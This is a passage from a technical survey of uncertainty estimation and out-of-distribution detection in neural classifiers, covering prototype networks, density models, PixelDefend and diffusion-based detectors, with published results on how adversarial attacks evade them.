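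The loss function treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, pushing K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for every other class. The values need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero at once. Each prototype is a running average of its class's features, which avoids the unstable training that had led researchers to abandon earlier radial basis networks.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, DUQ without constraints matched the 92.4% accuracy of a softmax network. With a constraint described below, it distinguished clothes from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for the softmax network.

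### High confidence far from the data

By contrast, ordinary networks can make high-confidence predictions far from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits are Vₗx + aₗ, a linear function of the input x plus a constant.

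The theorem's only condition is that no Vₗ has two identical rows, meaning that no two logits respond to the input in exactly the same way anywhere. If this holds, then for almost every input x, the softmax confidence at the rescaled input tx approaches 1 as t grows.

The proof considers the points tx as t grows from 0, which form a ray from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. There the logit of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of that region's matrix. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ·x and every other logit grows linearly with t, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. Two classes can tie for the largest vₖ·x only on a set of inputs with zero volume, because their rows differ.

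The theorem also covers a prototypical network with ReLU features, under the same condition, because a softmax over squared distances to one prototype per class is equivalent to a linear layer followed by a softmax. The point (−10, 0) in the table is a small example.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then moved the rescaled images back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of these images still received a confidence above 95%.

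They also proved the contrasting result for radial basis functions on raw inputs. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training point xᵢ. Far from all the training points every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the m classes gets a probability near 1/m. The probabilities are within η of 1/m once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

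r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + mη)),

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes.

This guarantee doesn't hold for DUQ, because DUQ measures distance after a deep network has transformed the input. For large enough t, ReLU features along a line have the form φ(tx) = tBx + b for some matrix B. As t grows further, the score of class c falls to zero unless W_cBx is zero, in which case the score stays the same however far the input moves along the line.

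### Close to the wrong prototype

Even a guarantee for distant inputs would not help against an attack that moves an image's features close to the wrong prototype. The Mahalanobis detector has the same basic weakness. In the example above, an attack that moved the features from (0, 0) to (2, 0.1) would get a kernel score of 0.99 for the wrong class, which is higher than many clean images get.

A radial basis output may make the attacker's task simpler. With a separate detector, the attacker has to balance changing the label against keeping the distance small. In DUQ, raising K_c for a wrong class does both, so an ordinary targeted attack on the classifier is also an attack on the detector.

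In Hein and colleagues' second experiment, training networks to have low confidence far from the data helped much less in detecting adversarial examples than in detecting noise. They used ordinary softmax networks, but with the same aim as radial basis outputs. The networks learned to have low confidence on noise images and on worst-case noise, meaning the highest-confidence images they could find near each noise image. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling test images from worst-case noise rose from 0.035 to 0.999. For PGD attacks on test images, with a large budget of 0.1 per pixel value, it rose from 0.034 to only 0.512, about the same as guessing. The training helped more with attacks on SVHN, where it raised the AUROC to 0.778.

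Goodfellow and colleagues' shallow radial basis network had very low confidence on the FGSM examples it misclassified. That result may not carry over to DUQ, because DUQ applies its kernel to features from a deep network, which an attacker can exploit to shift those features. van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on unfamiliar images, but their main experiments include no attacks.

### Feature collapse

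Unfamiliar inputs can also be near a prototype without an attacker, for instance because known and unknown classes overlap in feature space. One cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate it with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, that normally lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, so a classifier can ignore x₂ and give the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0).

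Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ represents. If x₂ is a medical measurement, the classifier should flag a value of 1,000, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. We can't tell which case applies from the training labels, because x₂ is irrelevant to them in both.

DUQ counters collapse with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

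It penalises the network if the summed scores respond too strongly or too weakly to the input. A one-sided version, which penalises only overly strong responses, left areas of high certainty far from the data in a two-dimensional test.

The penalty made a large difference when CIFAR-10 was the training set and house numbers were the unfamiliar inputs:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 |
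| Ordinary softmax network | 0.906 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 |
| Five softmax networks combined | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, measuring distance to prototypes did worse than an ordinary softmax. With the penalty, DUQ's classification accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and each pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27. On Fashion-MNIST, a weak penalty improved detection slightly, but a strong one made it worse.

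It is unclear why the penalty works. The gradient is a single direction in the input space, so for a CIFAR-10 image the network can still be insensitive to changes in the other 3,071 directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation speculative. DUQ is also hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. Training worked after spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty, but it still needed careful tuning.

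Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, by dividing the layer's weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. It belongs to a more general remedy, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes as limiting sensitivity from both sides:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

The upper bound b is the Lipschitz constant and keeps the features smooth. The lower bound a rules out collapse if it is above zero. A function with both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz.

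The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x), giving x + g(x). If spectral normalisation keeps the Lipschitz constant of g at some c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the block changes any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These bounds multiply across blocks. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, they allow the network to shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it about 58 times, so the guarantee is weak, although actual changes may be much smaller.

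Any continuous function that compresses the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images into 512 features must also give some different images the same features, however it is trained. *probly* (2026) therefore describes the feature map of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a detector that combines spectral normalisation with residual connections, as only approximately bi-Lipschitz. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both bi-Lipschitz bounds into the network's design and uses that design in DUQ instead of the gradient penalty. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the reliability of these methods still depends on the choice of architecture and training.

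Preventing collapse does little to reveal small attacks. The lower bound guarantees only that the features move by at least a‖δ‖, which may be far less than the normal variation within a class. If a network preserved pixel distances perfectly, small perturbations would be as hard to notice in feature space as in the raw image. The upper bound is more useful against an attacker because it limits how far a perturbation can move the features.

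### Prototypes for parts of a picture

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced a different kind of prototype classifier, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. Its prototypes stand for parts of an object, such as the head of a bird, so that a person can see which parts led to a prediction. The network turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the picture. It then computes a similarity score for each prototype p,

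g(x) = max over patches z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + κ)),

where κ is a small positive constant. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes. A weighted sum of the similarities gives one logit per species, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each prototype starts with weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, and the last stage of training adjusts these weights. Training also replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training picture of the same species, so people can look at it.

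ProtoPNet should have low confidence on a picture that matches none of its prototypes. Similarity approaches zero as distance grows, so if every patch is far from every prototype, all logits are close to zero and each species gets a probability of about 0.5%. Unlike Snell and colleagues' formula, ProtoPNet's doesn't cancel the overall distance before the softmax.

PIP-Net, a later network of this kind, is supposed to decline to answer when an image matches none of its prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained PIP-Net models on skin lesions and on bone X-rays, then showed them photographs of birds. The models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar and never declined to answer.

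A high similarity to a prototype can also be misleading. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to change ProtoPNet's similarity scores rather than its predicted label. The attack raised a prototype's similarity to a patch of their choice and lowered it where the prototype had matched before. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The networks still classified all the altered images correctly.

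They also found the opposite error, a low similarity between pictures that look the same to people. They trained ProtoPNets on data in which the images of 100 of the 200 species were strongly compressed JPEGs. When they replaced a compressed test image with the uncompressed original, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to treat compression as a feature of the species, but the picture of the prototype did not show this. Kim and colleagues' deepfake detector also treated a difference in file format as a difference in content.

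### Tampering with the prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek studied a stronger attacker who can alter the model. They took a bird classifier that uses part prototypes and replaced every prototype with the closest patch from photographs of cars. The retrained model was 85.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. A smaller network's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. One car headlight matched a bird's eye. A small distance to a prototype can therefore help classify a picture without meaning that the two share anything a person would recognise.

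Their second attack planted a backdoor in PIP-Net, a hidden rule that changes the diagnosis whenever a small pattern appears in a corner of the image. They retrained the network to give the opposite answer for images with the pattern, while keeping each image's features close to those of the unaltered version. On skin lesions, the backdoor worked for 82% to 91% of images, depending on the network. In the best case, accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The prototypes displayed to explain the diagnosis stayed almost the same when the diagnosis changed. A detector that used distances in this feature space would probably have little evidence of the attack.

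### Accuracy under attack

Some of the more encouraging evidence for prototype classifiers comes from text. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, added prototypes to three language models and trained them to classify film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. The attacks replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "breeze" with "wind", or altered single characters. Some attacks queried the prototype model directly, while others reused altered texts that had fooled three other models. In both cases, the prototype versions were more robust overall than the same language models with an ordinary output layer.

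Training on attacked examples improved robustness more than prototypes did. The prototype models were less robust when they had few prototypes or when training clustered the texts more tightly around the prototypes. Yang and colleagues' prototype loss is designed to produce tight clusters, so a feature space that makes unfamiliar inputs easy to reject may not be the best for resisting attacks. None of the attacks used the models' gradients.

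The evidence from images is less favourable. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Two of the networks were ProtoPNets with 20 prototypes per class, built on the standard image classifiers ResNet20 and VGG16. The attackers could query a network but did not know its parameters. The table shows accuracy on 500 attacked images, half showing blank bubbles and half filled.

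| Attack | ResNet20 | ResNet20 with prototypes | VGG16 | VGG16 with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L∞ budget 16/255 | 0.4% | 33.4% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| ADBA, L∞ budget 16/255 | 27.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Transfer attack, L2 budget 2 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Transfer attack, one pixel | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 54.6% |

The Square attack repaints random square areas of an image and keeps the changes that bring the class probabilities closer to a mistake. ADBA needs only the predicted labels. For the transfer attacks, Acharya and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and attacked the substitute. An attack that flipped every image of one class and none of the other would give an accuracy of 50%.

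Prototypes helped ResNet20 against the first two attacks but made both networks far more vulnerable to a change of one pixel. The study's six networks without prototypes all classified every image correctly under that attack. The ProtoPNets used cosine similarity, which compares directions rather than distances, so the result might differ for Chen and colleagues' original version. The tests measured only accuracy, not whether a threshold on similarity would have flagged the attacked images.

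Printing the attacked ballots and scanning them again made most of the attacks ineffective. The ProtoPNets then classified at least 99.2% of images correctly under seven of the eight attacks. The eighth, a transfer attack with an L1 budget (a limit on the sum of all changes), lowered their accuracy to 69% and 76%. The prototypes probably contributed little to these results, because the ordinary ResNet20 and VGG16 did about as well on the same seven attacks and only somewhat worse on the eighth, at 60% and 56%.

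*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) trains a network to keep the features of attacked images close to prototypes computed from clean ones. It reports higher accuracy than other defences on CIFAR-100, both on clean images and under a standard set of strong attacks. This approach tries to classify attacked images correctly rather than flag them, and if it succeeds, their distance to the prototype looks normal. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that for some classifiers that simply choose the nearest prototype, a robustness certificate can replace testing with attacks.

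## Probability density as a measure of unfamiliarity

Prototypes, class averages and stored examples are all rough guides to where the training data lie. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, describe both the neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance as crude estimates of local density. For a Gaussian the link is exact, because −log p is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A generative model, which learns the distribution of whole images, might estimate the density much more accurately. A density detector therefore uses the score

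s(x) = −log p(x)

and flags inputs of low density. However, a density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost none of the probability.

### How models compute a density

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts an image one value at a time, row by row. For each value it gives a probability to all 256 possible levels, based on the values before it. The probability of the image is the product

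p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}).

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns images into vectors z = f(x) with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image follows from

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for stretching. If f doubles volumes around x, the density at x is twice the density at f(x). Flows use layers that make this term quick to compute, for example by leaving half the numbers unchanged and using them to shift and rescale the other half.

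A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. It yields an estimate of the score, which *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) defines as the gradient of log p. The score points in the direction in which the density p rises fastest. A detector can also add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the result and the original.

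Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each value would score 8 bits per dimension. A lower score means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood it assigned to other images.

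| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |

The model was trained on images of animals and vehicles, but it assigned a much higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. A detector that flags low density would therefore flag real CIFAR-10 images before house numbers. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, which generate images from short codes, showed the same problem. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result.

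The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variance of the pixels. Suppose that a model is a Gaussian with variance v in each of D dimensions. Images with the same mean but variance w then have an average log-density of

−(D/2) log(2πv) − Dw/(2v),

which rises as w falls. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified type of flow, an approximation of this kind predicts the higher likelihood of house numbers whatever the model's parameters. It also predicts that draining an image of contrast should raise its likelihood, and it did.

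### The most probable point is not a typical one

High-dimensional Gaussians show how an input can have a very high density and still be abnormal. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has the log-density

log p(x) = −1536 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2.

The squared length of a sample from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions averages 3,072, so samples lie about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The log-density at the centre is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples practically never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball in this space multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

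The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, and the log-density at the centre is about 39 standard deviations above the samples' mean, too high for an ordinary sample. A model of photographs may similarly assign a constant-colour image a much higher density than it assigns to typical photographs.

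This suggests flagging inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. A typicality test flags x if

|−log p(x) − H| > τ,

where H is the average of −log p over ordinary data. It can also average −log p over a group of images, which makes small differences easier to detect. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a Glow model trained on house numbers rejected 98% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of pairs of house numbers. This is the easier direction, in which plain likelihood also works. With a Glow model trained on CelebA faces, the log-likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, so the test could not reject one group without rejecting the other.

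Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when the detector receives only one input at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) tests this case using a likelihood bound from a diffusion model and reports large improvements. The unfamiliar inputs included house numbers and constant images.

### Changing the coordinates changes the ranking

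Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that these failures could persist even with a perfect model, because the true density depends on how inputs are represented and so does not determine which ones are anomalous.

For example, suppose a machine cuts squares whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Every side length has density 1, so no square is more unusual than another. If we describe the squares by area, a square with side 0.1 has density 5 and one with side 0.9 has density 0.56. If we use the square root of the side length instead, the densities are 0.63 and 1.90, so the order is reversed even though the squares and their probabilities are the same.

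In general, an invertible change of coordinates f gives

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can produce almost any ranking. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and replace only the last coordinate with

∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt.

This stretches space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), which divides the density p(x) by that factor and leaves s(x). A typicality test fails too. They show that in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

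Nobody scrambles images like this on purpose, but pixel values also depend on choices about cameras and processing. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, an image has many black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels' colours fill only a thousandth of the volume that the black pixels' colours fill, so both have the same density. A perfect density detector accepts the white pixels but flags a particular dark grey that looks almost black.

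One objection is that house numbers lie entirely outside the distribution of CIFAR-10, so a perfect model would give them zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. But if the noise is very slight, the density at a house number could still be tiny. Imperfect models may therefore explain much of the house-number result. Le Lan and Dinh's argument does establish that anyone using a density detector needs a reason for their choice of coordinates.

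### Ratios, local dimension and better coordinates

A likelihood ratio compares two densities, p(x)/q(x), where q is a background distribution that describes the anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If q comes from a general-purpose image compressor, for instance, it also gives simple pictures a high density, which offsets the high density that p gives to house numbers.

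The ratio requires a guess about what anomalies look like, and so does plain density, because it amounts to a ratio with a uniform background. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. But inputs that are uniformly distributed in one set of coordinates are generally not uniformly distributed in another. The guess is even harder against an attacker, who can change the distribution of attacks after seeing q.

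Another remedy combines density with local dimension, the number of directions in which the model's samples vary around an input. Suppose a model places 99.9% of its probability on a 20-dimensional surface and 0.1% on a 10-dimensional one. Both extend about 1 unit in each direction along the surface and are 0.01 units thick in every other direction. The density on the 10-dimensional surface is then about 0.001 × 100¹⁰ = 10¹⁷ times as high, though only one sample in a thousand comes from it. A detector can flag inputs with high density but unusually low local dimension. This could catch simple pictures such as house numbers, but its benefit against attacks on ordinary photographs is less clear.

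A more practical choice is to model features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods in the feature space of pretrained networks, and matched the best existing detectors of unfamiliar images. They conclude that earlier failures came from computing likelihood on pixels, not from likelihood itself. Against attacks, however, feature likelihood has the same problem as feature distance, because an attack can move an image's features into a dense region of the wrong class.

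### PixelDefend

Small attacks are in one way easier for a density model to detect than images of house numbers, because they add unnatural patterns to individual pixels, and PixelCNN, a density model, is very sensitive to such patterns. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and ranked the likelihood of each new image among those of the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a small p-value is suspicious. The test worked best on FGSM and the basic iterative method, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples also had noticeably low p-values.

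Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. A low likelihood therefore indicates unusual pixel patterns, which may be harmless.

Song and colleagues also tried to repair attacked images with PixelDefend, which replaces each value in an image in turn with the one to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 steps of the original on the 0–255 scale. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. For perturbations of up to 8/255, PixelDefend raised a ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46% against the basic iterative method and from 0% to 78% against Carlini-Wagner, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

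They expected an attack on the whole system to be difficult. The repair involves so many steps that gradients vanish when backpropagated through it, and 10 hours of computation on 100 images produced no successful attack. They also argued that because the classifier and PixelCNN are trained separately, a change that fools the classifier is unlikely to make the image more probable under PixelCNN.

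Stronger attacks defeated both the detector and the repair. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) set the likelihood threshold of a PixelCNN detector to give a 1% false positive rate, and the detector caught 99.7% of PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it. When the attack also maximised the likelihood, the detector caught none, and the attacked images had higher likelihoods than the originals. A typicality test might flag unusually high likelihoods, but the attacker could presumably stop raising the likelihood once it looked ordinary.

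The same study attacked the repair without using gradients. It changed the image slightly in random directions and compared the system's outputs to estimate the best direction for the attack. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 10%, compared with 75% under a weaker attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got a similar result with a simpler method. They ran the repair normally but computed the gradient as if the repair returned its input unchanged, which is roughly true because it alters each value only a little. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained on adversarial examples made it no more robust than that training alone.

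Athalye and colleagues examined Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest picture that a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. These are on-surface attacks, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. The actual defence doesn't always find the closest picture, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

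### One generative model per class

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, removed the vulnerable classifier. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify a picture x, it searches each model for the code z whose generated picture G_c(z) matches x best, and computes

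ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z)],

where K(z) penalises unusual codes and σ is a fixed scale. The class with the highest value wins, apart from small corrections in one version. The method is thus close to measuring the distance from x to a learned surface for each class. It also adds a constant to each class's score before normalising, so that a picture far from every surface gets about equal probabilities for all ten digits.

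The table shows accuracy on MNIST under the most effective of many attacks for each image.

| Model | No attack | L2 budget 1.5 | L∞ budget 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues' robust network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
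| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

No model did best under every budget, but analysis by synthesis held up well against L2 perturbations, and most of its adversarial examples looked to people like something between two digits. A perturbation of length ε can change the distance to any generated picture by at most ε, which guarantees a minimum L2 change needed to alter the label. This minimum averaged 0.69, provided that the search had found the best codes.

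The search also makes gradients hard to compute, so gradient-based attacks might have failed even if the method was not robust. Schott and colleagues therefore included attacks that need no gradients and one designed for this model, which moves the picture towards the best match from another class. The dataset is the greater limitation, since a first attempt on CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

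### Why photographs are harder

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained flows with a density for each class. The flows reached 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on MNIST. The researchers then tried to fool the classifier while keeping the likelihood above the detection threshold. One attack, which started from a real image of another class and moved towards the target image, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on no MNIST image. A gradient-based attack succeeded on only 3% of the CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look excellent.

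Blends of two images from different classes were far less likely than real digits on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they were more likely than real photographs, so the attack could pass through them undetected.

The label also makes little difference to the likelihood of an image. With ten classes, a log-likelihood about 14 nats higher than that of every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence. The log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands and varies between images by much more than 14 nats, so a photograph paired with the wrong label does not stand out as unlikely.

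Fetaya and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect model can still fail. In their example, almost all of class A lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a tiny share lies inside the ball. An even smaller share of class B lies there, so the correct label inside the ball is A. The model matches class B exactly but spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell together.

In 3,072 dimensions, with a shell 0.01 thick, the ball holds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the combined volume. The model therefore gives class A almost no probability inside the ball and confidently predicts B there. This error hardly affects its overall fit, because so few data points lie in the ball. But nearly every point of class A is within 0.01 of the ball, and an attacker who moves one inside changes the prediction and raises the likelihood. This works on about half of all inputs.

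### Detectors based on diffusion models

Diffusion models generate much better images than the models above, but their likelihoods are not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as other likelihoods, and most diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction instead.

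The score offers a more direct link to distance. If an image contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best denoised version is

x + σ² ∇ log p(x),

where p is the density of noisy images. The length of the score is therefore the distance between the image and its denoised version, divided by σ². If denoising returns an image to the surface of natural images, this estimates how far the image lies from that surface, which distances to scattered training examples cannot do. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* cites evidence from 2021 that the length of the score effectively separates adversarial examples from clean images.

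Other detectors compare a model's output before and after denoising. *MDD* (2025) protects systems that verify a speaker's identity from a recording. It computes the verification score s of the recording and the score s′ of a version denoised by a diffusion model. It flags the recording if |s − s′| exceeds a threshold set using only unattacked recordings. Denoising should barely change the score of an unattacked recording but remove much of an attack's effect.

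This assumes that the diffusion model removes the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaning rarely restores the original image and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation. It also found that Athalye and colleagues' shortcut of treating the cleaning step as the identity gives misleading gradients here, because diffusion models change even clean images considerably. A test that relies on the shortcut can make such a defence look stronger than it is.

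Better gradients give lower estimates of robustness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that one early method cleans images in at most eight steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists a 2024 attack through the diffusion process that lowered accuracy by about 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that randomness can also hide useful gradients and create a false sense of robustness.

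These results concern cleaning images rather than detecting attacks, but a detector that compares outputs before and after cleaning relies on the same step. The closest direct test is on a related problem, telling generated images from real photographs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that detectors that use reconstruction for this are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and concludes that their reliability and security in practice need rethinking.

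## Unfamiliar inputs when nobody is attacking

Natural OOD inputs should be easier to detect than attacks, because nobody has searched for the ones that the detector misses. Researchers divide them loosely into far OOD inputs, which look nothing like the training data, and near OOD inputs, which resemble it, such as images of dogs given to a network trained only on cats. Distance scores often do well on far inputs but can fail on near ones, however carefully the distance is computed.

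### Far features and a foreign source

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a distance detector tests whether an input's features lie far from the training features, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. Because of feature collapse, an input from a different source can still have features close to the training features. For example, a network that tells cars from trucks needs no features for recognising dogs, and a dog may share the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

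To demonstrate this, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Softmax confidence doesn't help when features overlap, because the network computes it from the same features.

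Three classes are very few, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the features of ImageNet pictures from those of unfamiliar pictures, using the true labels, and tested it on new pictures of both kinds. No real detector has these labels, so they treat the result as the best that any method based on these features could achieve. Even this classifier misclassified many pictures in the harder test sets. One such set is ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from the larger ImageNet collection that show none of the 1,000 classes. In a later test with bigger models, the largest, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an AUROC below 0.95 on this set, where a perfect score is 1.

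The linear classifier's result is better read as an estimate of how much information the features contain than as an upper limit on how well any distance score can do. If the unfamiliar inputs formed a ring around the familiar ones, for example, distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly, but no straight line could. The estimate is probably fair, because the labelled classifier did better than all the standard detectors in the comparison.

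### Directions that only add noise

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, a distance score can obscure it. Suppose that features follow the Gaussian model exactly and that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by six standard deviations in a single direction. This adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With 32 features, the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 8, and the AUROC is about 0.99. With 512 features, the other 511 directions contribute only noise, the standard deviation rises to 32, and the AUROC drops to about 0.78.

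Li and colleagues measured this effect on the four ImageNet networks. They found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features, pooled together, vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, the AUROC rose almost to that of the labelled classifier.

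However, choosing the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the choice doesn't transfer to other kinds. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on close-up textures and on nature photographs from iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score, which is meant to discount uninformative directions using the training data alone, improved detection little or not at all for the transformers.

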